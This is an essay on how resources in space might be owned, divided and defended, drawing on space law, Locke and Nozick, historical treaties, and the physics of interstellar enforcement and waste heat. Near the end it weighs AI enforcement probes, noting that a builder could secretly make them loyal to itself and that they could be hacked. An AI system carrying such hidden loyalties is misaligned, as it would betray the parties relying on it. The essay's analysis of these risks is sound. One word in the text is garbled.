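Under space law, a country cannot become the owner of a place by possessing it first. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids any nation to appropriate the Moon or another celestial body by claiming, using or occupying it. Most lawyers think this also rules out private title to land there, because a government cannot grant land it is not allowed to own.

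The treaty does not say who owns material that somebody has dug up. Supporters of space mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water. Critics answer that ore, unlike fish, does not replace itself, so a company that removes all of it has in effect appropriated the place.

The Moon Agreement (1979) would have settled more of the question of who owns these resources if more countries had joined. It declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind", bars ownership of resources in place and commits its members to set up an international system to govern mining once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

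Several countries have instead passed national laws. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell the space resources they extract, while stating that the United States claims no sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since adopted similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, say that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. About sixty countries had signed them by early 2026, but Russia and China had not.

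A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is drafting recommended principles on space resources, under a work plan that runs to 2027. The principles would not by themselves bind countries, even if the General Assembly endorsed them.

Suppose a company is the first to reach an icy crater near the Moon's south pole. It cannot own the crater, but under American law it can own the ice it extracts, and it still owns its equipment on the Moon. Other countries must show due regard for its work. The Artemis Accords also provide for "safety zones", areas around an operation where others are asked to coordinate to avoid harmful interference. A zone is supposed to be temporary and does not confer ownership, but it could keep latecomers away from the best ice for as long as the mining lasts.

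These laws come close to the rule of capture. A miner owns what it takes out and has little reason to leave anything for later. A patient actor cannot buy the ice and leave it in the ground, because nobody can sell title to the deposit. The patient actor keeps its right to visit the crater, but the ice may be gone when it arrives.

Still, the Outer Space Treaty's ban on owning places gives slow actors some protection. A country cannot lawfully claim a whole moon by landing there first, and has to extract resources to own them. This limits fast actors while mining is slow and expensive, but it would matter much less if robots could build more robots and mine an entire asteroid within a few years. A country can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice.

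### Does a patient actor lose anything it had?

When others claim unowned resources, a patient actor keeps everything it already owns but loses the chance to expand later. Philosophers disagree about whether this loss gives it grounds for complaint.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people make unowned things theirs by working on them, as long as there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Philosophers call this condition the *Lockean proviso*. In Locke's example, someone who drinks from a river harms no one, because the next person finds as much water as before.

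Locke's proviso protects only people whose claims others recognise. *Original Assignment of Private Property*, a survey of the subject, notes that Locke's theory allowed colonists to homestead American land freely, because he thought Indians still lived in a state of nature.

Robert Nozick proposed a weaker proviso in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished two ways that taking an unowned thing can make other people worse off: they may lose the chance to improve their lives by taking it themselves, or they may lose the free use of what they used before. Nozick's version prohibits only takings that cause the second kind of loss, and it allows even those if the owner compensates the people affected. A person may therefore take the last free field if its former users end up no worse off, but may not take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes.

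Suppose a community plans to deliberate for 200 years and then settle some asteroids, a plan worth 50 units to it. Others claim every suitable asteroid first, and their mining makes metals cheaper, which is worth 5 units to the community. On a plain reading of Locke, the last claimants wrong the community because they leave nothing as good for it. Under Nozick's test, the community has no complaint, because it never used the asteroids and is 5 units better off than if nobody had claimed them. It would have a complaint if it had been studying one of the asteroids and the new owner shut it out without compensation.

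Nozick avoided the stricter version, which forbids taking a resource if that leaves others nothing to take, because it would prevent anyone from ever owning land. If the person who takes the last field wrongs everyone after him, the person who took the second-to-last field also did wrong, because he left the next person unable to take a field without doing wrong. The same argument applies to every earlier field, including the first. It would also forbid anyone to use an asteroid that a patient actor might want in a thousand years, even if people needed its metals now.

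But Nozick's version places few demands on fast-growing actors. They must leave the community no worse off than it would be if nobody owned the frontier, and in a rich economy almost any cheap goods will make up the difference. The reason for the delay doesn't matter, so a community that waited to avoid a terrible mistake would have no claim, just like someone who forgot to claim an asteroid.

A less demanding reading of Locke would let each early arrival take a fair share and leave the rest. If a hundred groups had equal claims, an expansionist could take a hundredth of the asteroids without wronging anyone. Under first possession, though, the rest would go to the next fast group to arrive. The community would need a way to reserve its share before it was ready to use it.

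## Have resources been divided before anyone could use them?

Governments have several times agreed on who would get a resource before most of them could use it. Such an agreement would help a patient actor if it could keep its share until it was ready to use it. It can also help actors who intend to hurry, because racing to claim a resource wastes part of the resource's value.

### Why agreement is easier before the race

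Suppose two parties want a prize worth 100, and racing for it would destroy half its value. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the second 40 per cent, so their expected gains from racing are 30 (60 per cent of 50) and 20. If they agree to split the prize 60/40 instead, they get 60 and 40, twice as much.

Any other split that gives the first party between 30 and 80 would also leave both parties at least as well off as racing. A deal is possible even if both parties are overconfident. If each were certain of winning, it would still expect only 50 from the race, and it could get that from an equal split.

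An agreement also removes risk. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that the United States should prefer 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of the whole pie, and so should be willing to share the benefits of superintelligence. An actor that values every additional resource equally would not care about the risk, but would still gain by avoiding the waste.

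All this depends on the parties not knowing who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists the "veil of ignorance" among the reasons some opportunities to prepare close early. Suppose the parties have agreed on the 60/40 split, and one of them then discovers that it would certainly win. If taking everything still destroyed half the prize, that party would get 50 by doing so. It would therefore keep the agreement if its share were 60 but break it if its share were 40.

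A beaten rival has little reason to keep racing, though, so the waste would probably shrink. If the winner could take everything while wasting only 10, it would end up with 90. Breaking the agreement would then gain it 30 if it had been promised 60, or 50 if it had been promised 40. This is the commitment problem again. The agreement survives only if the winner would lose more than it gains by breaking it, through penalties or lost trade.

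An actor that would never have raced also gets less from the bargain. Its expected gain from racing is zero, so the others can leave it out and lose nothing. To get a share, a patient actor must be able to race or have something else the others want, such as a vote or a signature.

### Tordesillas and Berlin

In 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, Castile and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which set a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands. Castile could claim new lands west of the line and Portugal those east of it. Neither knew what lands were on its side, and navigators could not measure longitude accurately enough to find the line.

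The two crowns only partly kept to the treaty. In 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim to the Moluccas, the islands that produced cloves. Spain later colonised the Philippines, although they lay on the Portuguese side, and Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far to the west of the line. In 1750 the two countries abandoned the line and divided South America largely according to who occupied what.

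Nobody had consulted the people who lived in these lands or the other European powers. Francis I of France reportedly demanded to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. The pope's approval somewhat influenced Catholic rulers, but only Spanish and Portuguese ships could keep others out. France, England and the Netherlands founded colonies in the Americas once they had the ships, and the Dutch also took most of Portugal's spice trade.

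At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, mostly European, agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa. No ruler from sub-Saharan Africa took part, although the land already had owners. The rules required the governments to notify each other of new claims on the coast and to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights, a condition known as *effective occupation*. European governments drew most of Africa's modern borders after the conference, in treaties with one another.

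The European powers mostly avoided fighting one another over African borders until the First World War, so the rules gave some protection to the parties that made them. The rules did less to ensure that promises to anyone else were kept. King Leopold II of Belgium had promised free trade in the Congo, where the powers recognised his private state. He then created monopolies in rubber and ivory, and treated land as vacant if Africans did not live on it or farm it.

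The rule of effective occupation disadvantaged slow claimants, even European ones. Portugal claimed the land between Angola and Mozambique, partly because Portuguese travellers had explored it long before. In January 1890 Britain demanded that Portuguese forces leave disputed parts of it. The rule formally covered only coasts, but Britain rejected Portugal's historical claims inland too, and Portugal gave way to Britain's much stronger navy.

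### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which leaves the dispute unsettled. No country gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no country may make a new claim, and nothing a country does there strengthens or weakens an old one.

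This last rule removes the main reason to hurry. A country that builds ten research stations gets no better title than one that builds none. Norway can leave almost all of its sector empty without risking its claim.

Countries have complied well with the Antarctic Treaty. Britain and Argentina fought a war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 without abandoning it. Countries with a vote under the treaty can inspect one another's stations, although no outside body can force a country to obey. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining, and until 2048 they can lift the ban only if all of them consent. But mining in Antarctica would have been very expensive, so stronger countries have not had to give up much.

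Apart from the twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty, only countries that carry out substantial research in Antarctica can vote on these decisions. In the 1980s Malaysia complained at the United Nations that a small group of countries was managing a continent that should belong to everyone, but it joined the treaty in 2011.

### Satellite positions for countries without satellites

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator, so a fixed dish on the ground can receive its signals. Satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with each other if they are too close together, which limits the number of good positions.

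Under the ITU's ordinary procedure, the first country to file for an orbital position has priority over later applicants, but it must start using the position within seven years. Poorer countries feared that nothing would be left by the time they could afford a satellite. In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their own territory, but other governments rejected the claims. By 1988 the ITU's members had completed a plan that reserves at least one orbital position, with frequencies to use there, for every member country, whether or not it has a satellite.

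The ITU has no police and cannot fine a country for breaking its rules. But an operator that ignores them may suffer interference with its own signals, and it needs governments' permission to sell its service in their countries. A stronger party therefore loses something by taking a weaker one's orbital position, even if nobody retaliates. An asteroid's owner would not have this protection, because a miner can take the ore without damaging its own equipment.

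The reserved positions cover only some frequencies, and fast-growing satellite networks in lower orbits use the first-come procedure. A reserved position can also get worse while it is unused. Under an older plan for broadcasting satellites, newer networks had reduced many countries' protection from interference, and in 2019 the ITU gave dozens of those countries a chance to obtain better positions.

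### The deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. Parts of this seabed are covered in nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Only a few rich countries seemed likely to be able to mine them.

The Law of the Sea Convention (1982) placed deep-seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction under an International Seabed Authority. To get a mining site, a company from a rich country had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would give the company one half and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Authority's own mining enterprise. Since the company did not know which half it would get, it had good reason to make them equally valuable.

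The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. They objected to its limits on seabed production, its requirement to share mining technology and the way the International Seabed Authority would make decisions. In 1994 other countries agreed to change the rules to bring them in. The new terms removed the production limits and the technology requirement, and gave rich countries more power to block decisions. Britain and Germany joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention, so poorer countries gave up part of the original bargain without securing the agreement of the strongest power.

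Some developing countries have used the seabed areas reserved for them. Nauru, an island country of about 12,000 people, sponsored a company that explores one of these areas for nodules. The company belongs to a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, which supplies the money and technology that Nauru lacks.

In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within a week, an American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for one. Its application included ground that the Nauru-sponsored company was already exploring under its contract with the Authority. China, France and other countries objected. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its legal experts to examine whether companies with contracts were breaking their obligations. In January 2026 a new American rule made applying easier by letting companies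 seek exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company submitted a new application.

The United States has not joined the Law of the Sea treaty, and it holds that anyone may mine the seabed, much as anyone may fish on the high seas. Many other governments think the ban on taking these minerals outside the Authority's system binds every country. The Authority cannot stop a ship, but it can end a company's contract, and its roughly 170 members are not supposed to recognise title to minerals mined outside the system. That could make the metal harder to sell, though this would matter less if American buyers wanted all of it.

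### Proposals for dividing space

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that whoever first takes possession of resources in space will own them in practice, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". He doubts this is the best rule but does not claim to know what should replace it. Giving everyone an equal share, for example, would require deciding whether future generations and digital people count, and how much to leave as nature reserves. Leaders may realise that large-scale settlement is coming only a few years before it starts. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests allocating property in advance, partly because a general delay to settlement may need more international agreement than governments can reach.

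MacAskill would delay large claims anyway, with rules that could take effect only in certain circumstances. For example, a limit might begin once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. He thinks governments might accept this requirement with little resistance, because most of them consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely.

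He also favours agreements that expire unless the parties renew them. Countries set up Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, under temporary agreements. They began negotiating a permanent版 agreement after five years, and it took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

A temporary ban on claims would give slow actors time to prepare, but a temporary title is worth little to an owner who wants to wait 200 years. If the title had to be renewed every 20 years, with a 90 per cent chance of success each time, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. Agreements between rivals often fail in far less than 200 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and that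 the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

**Equal shares.** *If the stars were given out today* uses an estimate of 20 billion for the number of galaxies people could ever affect. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is two and a half galaxies each. If the galaxies were instead divided equally among states, each person in Tuvalu would get over 100,000 times as much as each person in India.

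When people are counted matters as much as the rule for dividing resources among them. According to the seminar summary *Space development property rights legal considerations*, a count for equal dividends would have to be instantaneous, or people would have more children or migrate to collect more. Suppose a patient community has 1 per cent of the population today. If its population stays the same while everyone else's grows tenfold before the count, its share falls to about 0.1 per cent.

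People could also share income instead of territory. *Splitting the Sun equally* considers giving everyone an equal payment from businesses that collect the Sun's energy, as Alaska does with oil money. A patient owner would not have to build anything to get paid. One concern in the post is that legal obstacles now would slow down the first companies, whose energy could make many goods very cheap. Payments also work better for sunlight than for ore, because the Sun will shine for billions of years after the first collectors go up, while an asteroid is gone once mined.

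**Auctions.** *Space*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports auctions because they allocate scarce resources to whoever will pay most. Even people who wanted to leave a place unused could bid for it, but they would need money, so the timing of the auction also matters. In the earlier example of two owners who start with 100 units each, the slower-growing one could bid for half of everything on the first day, but fifty years later it would have about 2 per cent of their combined wealth.

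AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a 2026 scenario that recommends how governments should handle advanced AI. In its epilogue, people receive claims to space and can trade them. The essay *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would buy up other people's galaxies, so wealth from before advanced AI would determine who owned space forever. It compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the government gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers gained control of the companies.

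One reader in a discussion of *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. That seems plausible if owners can wait for a good price, but the Russian sellers often could not, and neither could someone who needed money for medical treatment.

The critical essay proposes banning all sales of shares, as well as using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. This would stop a desperate or careless generation from selling what its descendants were waiting for, but it would also stop a community from exchanging a distant galaxy for a nearby asteroid that suited it better.

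The essay also suggests distributing space in stages. People might divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell for a later competition or civic process. The *AI 2040* plan discusses a similar option, in which 10 per cent of resources would be distributed immediately, another 10 per cent after a century and another 10 per cent after a millennium. Later rounds would include people who were not ready for the first. But a patient actor would probably have fallen behind in wealth and numbers by then, so later rounds would help it only if the rules did not favour either.

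Announcing any division can also start its own race on Earth, before anyone launches a probe. If people expect their shares to depend on what they own on a certain date, they have reason to take risks and oppose safety measures so that they are richer by then.

### Can an owner leave its share unused?

An owner that plans to wait for centuries needs to know whether it must occupy its share, whether someone else may use it in the meantime, and whether the title can lapse. Existing arrangements differ on all three.

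| Holding | Must the holder use it? | Can others use it in the meantime? | Does it lapse if idle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in Antarctica | No | Yes, for peaceful purposes such as research, without gaining a claim | Not while the treaty lasts |
| Satellite position in the ITU's reserved plan | No | Yes, if their networks do not interfere too much with the plan | No |
| Satellite position under the ordinary procedure | Yes, within seven years | Yes, by arrangement with the holder | Yes |
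| Contract to explore the seabed | Yes, under an agreed plan of work | Generally not for the same minerals | It ends after 15 years unless extended |

The Antarctic rule and the reserved satellite positions suit a patient owner best, but neither could simply be copied for all of space. Leaving a satellite position empty does fairly little harm to other countries, but leaving a hundredth of the asteroids untouched for 500 years might deprive billions of people of cheaper metals. Those people would have a strong reason to demand a rule like effective occupation.

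*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* doubts that many shares would stay idle, since almost any owner could have its share mined and the output sent to Earth. Such mining does not help a community that wants the asteroids left intact or does not yet know what it wants them for.

Leasing could satisfy both sides when use does not destroy the resource. Suppose a community owns the right to collect a fixed amount of sunlight, which brings in the same income every year. If investors discount future income at 5 per cent a year, the first 100 years of income account for more than 99 per cent of the right's market value. A community that does not need the sunlight during that century could lease out the right, receive almost the full sale price and get the right back afterwards.

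A lease can't preserve ore that the tenant digs up, although an owner could lease out half its asteroids and keep the rest. A lease also protects the owner only if the tenant leaves when it ends. After a century, the tenant may have built cities around its collectors and grown far stronger than its landlord. It could then offer money instead of returning what it had used, as homesteaders did in the American West.

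## Could a division of space be enforced across great distances?

A lease on an asteroid is worth little if nobody can evict the tenant. On Earth, a court can usually send an officer within weeks. Between stars, enforcement would take years, because news of a violation cannot travel faster than light and ships will always be slower.

### How distance weakens punishment

Courts could work within the solar system. Sunlight reaches Neptune in about four hours, so a judge on Earth could question a witness there and hear the answer the same day. But Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is a little over four light-years away. If a company there mined a neighbour's asteroid, people on Earth would see it more than four years later. A ship sent then at half the speed of light would take another eight and a half years, arriving about 13 years after the breach. A ship sent to the Andromeda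 galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, would arrive about five million years after a breach there, even at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

A late penalty deters less. In the earlier example, a neighbour could gain 90 by seizing a holding, and lost trade of 2 a period plus penalties of 5 a period were enough to stop it when d was 0.95. If each period is a year and the penalties start only in the thirteenth, they are worth about 51 instead of 95. Lost trade adds 38, for a total of just over 89, so the neighbour would still gain by seizing the holding. An actor that cared more about the distant future would mind the delay less. But it could discount the future by no more than about 0.000014 per cent a year if it were to give a penalty five million years away even half the weight of one today.

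An owner therefore needs enforcers that are already nearby when a breach happens, so the enforcers must travel with the settlers or ahead of them. *Space settlement and the time of perils* mentions Émile Torres's point that long journeys seem to rule out a federation that keeps the peace among planets, but adds that long journeys would also make war difficult. The researcher Anders Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and might want to decide beforehand on some things that should be true for all their descendants.

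### What it costs to send anything

Sending small machines to other galaxies might take few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assume that engineers can build a 30-gram machine that copies itself using material from an asteroid. In their scenario, a launcher in the solar system propels the machine towards another galaxy, so it carries only the rocket it needs to stop. The energy comes from a swarm of solar collectors, which robots build by taking Mercury apart. This takes only about 31 years because each new collector helps power the building of more.

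| Braking rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch weight | Bright galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The times in the last column are for launching two probes to each galaxy, or 40 at the highest speed, where dust destroys more of them. They depend on technology that nobody has built. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years.

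Conquest would take far more resources than settlement. On the same assumptions, an attacker using fusion-powered probes that travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light would have to launch about 450,000 tonnes for each tonne of weapons brought to a stop at the target, while a defender could build weapons on the spot.

People would also be hard to police because small probes take so little energy to launch. Launching one 5 kg antimatter probe would take roughly 1 per cent of the energy the world now uses in a year, a trivial amount for anyone with a share of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group could escape permanently by heading fast enough towards the edge of the reachable universe. By the time others noticed which way it had gone, the expansion of the universe would have put it beyond their reach.

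### Why space might favour owners

A setting is *defence-dominant* if holding something takes far fewer resources than seizing it. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that war between galaxies would be like this, though he notes that he is not a physicist and could be wrong about details. He imagines two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, each using most of its galaxy's energy. The attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender, probably more than it could gain by taking the other galaxy.

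A dispersed defender is hard to hit from far away. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Ignoring gravity, a space habitat that changed its speed by one metre a second, less than walking pace, could by then be about 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it.

Invaders also have to slow down, which reveals their approach. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that a braking rocket points its exhaust at its destination. A large fleet might burn its engines for thousands of years against a cold, dark sky. Braking with a magnetic sail would still give off radiation in every direction.

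### Why it might not

A weapon does not need to slow down before it reaches its target. A one-kilogram object at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries as much kinetic energy as about 130 million tonnes of TNT. The light of the launch would arrive about 25,000 years before the object if it were fired from Andromeda, but only about 16 days before if it were fired from Proxima Centauri.

Lasers are also much more dangerous at close range. An attacker in Andromeda would need a synchronised laser array nearly 100 million kilometres wide to focus near-infrared light on a spot 600 kilometres wide. From Proxima Centauri, an array about 160 kilometres wide would be enough. Millidge's argument is therefore more reassuring about distant galaxies than about neighbouring stars, where disputes over a division of space would probably start.

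Dispersal also has drawbacks for owners. A community could hide in moving habitats, but it would have to give up large solar collectors in predictable orbits, which may be the most efficient way to use a star. A community that wanted to stay in a particular valley on Earth could not protect itself by moving.

The argument also makes the large assumption that both sides are equally strong. Millidge thinks that a strong attacker could destroy a young or careless civilisation with far fewer resources. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers how one actor might outgrow everyone else by taking resources in space. One commenter suspects that growth on Earth could give that actor a decisive advantage before it expands into space. The slower side might also not expand at all. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests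 that AI systems working for police forces or governments might never settle space, because their organisations' rules or leaders don't allow it.

Attackers may already have the advantage near Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, better ways of moving and supplying spacecraft, and better tracking all help attackers. His argument concerns today's military satellites, so it is weak evidence about war between stars. But a faster-growing actor could disable a slower rival's satellites before either had left the solar system.

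### Does a larger defence work better?

An attacker can also concentrate its forces where the defender is weak. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides spend more. In its model of a ground invasion, the defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along a front, while the attacker packs as many troops as will fit into a few places.

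Suppose the front has ten places, each place fits at most one unit of troops per side, and the attacker must outnumber the defender two to one to break through. With two units on each side, the attacker puts one unit at each of two places. The defender has spread its troops evenly over all ten, so it has 0.2 units at each place, which stops 0.4 units of attackers there. The other 0.6 units get through at each of the two places, or 1.2 units in total. With four units on each side, 0.8 units get through in total. With five, the defender has half a unit at every place and nobody gets through.

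More spending therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defence has gaps, and then helps the defender as the gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe point to the German invasion of France in 1940, which went around the fortified Maginot Line. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's detailed models cover ground invasions and cyberattacks, not space. An owner with a few compact habitats might be able to protect every approach, but one whose claim covered thousands of asteroids might always have gaps in its defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe also doubt that the same pattern holds for missile defence, and fast projectiles in space are more like missiles than armies.

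One commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* put the chance that space is mostly defence-dominant at perhaps 80 per cent, reasoning that whoever arrives first can protect a holding with a small fraction of its resources. Nobody has fought a war over territory in space, so this estimate is a judgement, and the commenter would also want safeguards while the question remained open. Carlsmith was surprised at how often people told him they were "confident" that space is defence-dominant.

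### Actors that want the waste

Even if owners could defend themselves with few resources, they would avoid much waste by agreeing not to fight or race. Carlsmith expects better technology to help most actors reach such agreements, because they all prefer to avoid waste. But the "locusts" described at the start want the waste itself, so such an agreement would deny them what they want.

In the earlier example, racing for a prize worth 100 destroyed half of it and left the parties expecting to gain 30 and 20. Suppose the second party is a locust that values whatever either side burns as much as what it wins. The race is then worth 70 to it, 50 from the burning and 20 from its expected winnings. The other party still expects 30, which brings the total to 100, so no split of the prize is better for both. If the locust valued only the 25 it burned itself, the race would be worth 45 to it and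 a deal would still be possible.

Arms control fails for a similar reason. Most owners would gladly give up weapons if their rivals did the same, but a locust enjoys building them. It might still leave a neighbour alone, but only while an attack would slow its growth, since it has no interest in a peace with fewer weapons.

Locusts also make it risky to promise owners that they may do as they like on their own holdings. A patient actor wants that promise, but a locust could use it to build up its strength. Carlsmith says the usual answer is to ban locusts or keep them from growing too powerful. It would be hard to decide whom to ban, because competition rewards anyone who starts to want power for its own sake. Carlsmith calls locusts a special case that he picked to make the problem clear, so the fact that they are possible does not show that anyone will create them.

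### A single authority

A single authority could apply the same rules to everyone, prevent an arms race and stop anyone from creating locusts. It could not run distant systems from a capital, so it would need loyal agents in each one. Armstrong and Sandberg think the small number of stops in their plan would make central control easier.

The authority would also have to reach each region before others did. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could keep others from escaping by sending "police probes" to most of the universe, even if it had no other use for that space. But others could not easily distinguish this from conquest, and might send their own probes first. If the authority did arrive first, a patient actor would hold its share by the authority's permission, much like the creatures Hume described as too weak to resist those who ruled them.

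Carlsmith warns that preventing dangerous competition could require limits on settlement, reproduction, technology, military power and the kinds of minds people may create. He compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so they could not overthrow him. People who ask for a wise authority may get a tyrannical or incompetent one, or one that stops all growth and learning. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of control over locust-like actors. For a patient community, that control could mean inspectors with the power to examine everything it builds.

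### Deterrence among owners

Owners could instead defend themselves and threaten to retaliate, without anyone ruling the rest. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to prevent wars, and any war that breaks out is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely, but wars are shorter and cheaper.

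This would suit a patient actor if defence were cheap enough. In the earlier example, the slower-growing owner had 269 units after 50 years and the faster-growing one had 11,739. Suppose an attacker must spend three units to overcome each unit of defence. If the slower-growing owner spent 68 units on defence, about a quarter of its wealth, an attacker would have to spend 204 to take the remaining 201.

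That would stop an attacker seeking a profit, but not one willing to spend everything. Even if the slower owner spent all its wealth on defence, it would need about a 44-to-1 advantage to hold off the faster owner's entire 11,739 units. After another 50 years of the same growth, it would need 1,900 to 1. Allies could help, but help from other stars might arrive years after the attack.

### Machines that keep the treaty

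A third option is to send AI systems whose only job is to enforce an agreed division. They could act without waiting for orders from Earth and apply the same rules everywhere. Before launch, all the parties could inspect the machines and agree on what they may do. Armstrong and Sandberg raise the possibility of probes that nobody could reprogram and that, with the right backups, might last indefinitely. Such probes could solve the commitment problem described earlier, because a party that later outgrew the others could not reprogram them to escape its promise.

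Unchangeable machines would also preserve any mistakes in the treaty they enforced. If the treaty gave a community too small a share, nobody could correct it a century later. A way to amend the rules would solve this, but whoever controlled the amendments could use them to take other people's territory. The machines would also need enough force to stop the strongest settler, so a builder who secretly made them loyal to itself could use them as its own army.

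The machines would also have to resist hacking. In a simple model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find software flaws independently. If a machine has ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker will on average know 2.5 that the defender has missed. If each side finds nine, the average falls to 0.9. Careful testing before launch would therefore help a great deal, although one missed flaw shared by every machine could let an attacker disable them all.

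Even a loyal and secure machine would protect owners only from the breaches the treaty described. If ordered to keep trespassers out of a star system, it might do nothing about a neighbour that blocked the system's light from outside.

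## What physical harm can expansion elsewhere do to a holding?

Heat, shade and debris from neighbours' expansion can harm a patient owner's holding even if nobody ever crosses its boundary. The harm depends on how much energy the neighbours use and whether they use it on Earth, in orbit or around the Sun.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A computer that draws 500 watts warms its room as much as a 500-watt heater. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts this heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat matters little today, except in dense cities.

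Waste heat is strongest near its source. A data centre that uses a gigawatt on one square kilometre releases 1,000 watts per square metre, about four times the sunlight an average square metre of Earth absorbs. Wind disperses this heat, so a farm a few kilometres away might hardly warm. But the heat stays on Earth until the planet radiates it into space, so enough data centres and factories would warm the whole planet.

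Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, and people use about 20 trillion, or 6,000 times less. If energy use grows at a yearly rate g, waste heat reaches a fraction f of absorbed sunlight after

t = ln(6,000 × f)/ln(1 + g) years

For 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, this gives 180 years at 2.3 per cent growth and about 16 years at 30 per cent.

Earth would then warm until it radiated the extra heat away. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and Earth's surface averages about 288 degrees above absolute zero, so Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming comes to

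ΔT = 288 × ((1 + f)^(1/4) − 1)

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7°C | 180 | 16 |
| 8.6% | 6°C | 275 | 24 |
| 72% | 42°C | 368 | 32 |
| 181% | 85°C | 409 | 35 |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6°C because ecological models suggest that a fast rise of that size could cause much of the world's wildlife to collapse. At about 42°C, large amounts of water vapour could reach the upper atmosphere, and the planet could lose its oceans to space. They find that even 1 per cent annual growth in energy use would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

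In the last row, the surface reaches the boiling point of water. This matches a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who chose a growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year because it means tenfold growth every century, according to Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*. That rate is lower than the 2.9 per cent a year at which American energy use has typically grown since 1650, as he notes in Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011). Murphy made the calculation to show that such growth has to stop, and told UC San Diego that it is not a prediction.

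The formula probably understates the warming, because it leaves out changes such as extra water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against a climate simulation of industrial regions in 2100, the formula gave 0.36°C and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. In the first row of the table, waste heat adds 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as today's added greenhouse gases. By standard estimates of the climate's response, that would eventually warm Earth by almost 2°C.

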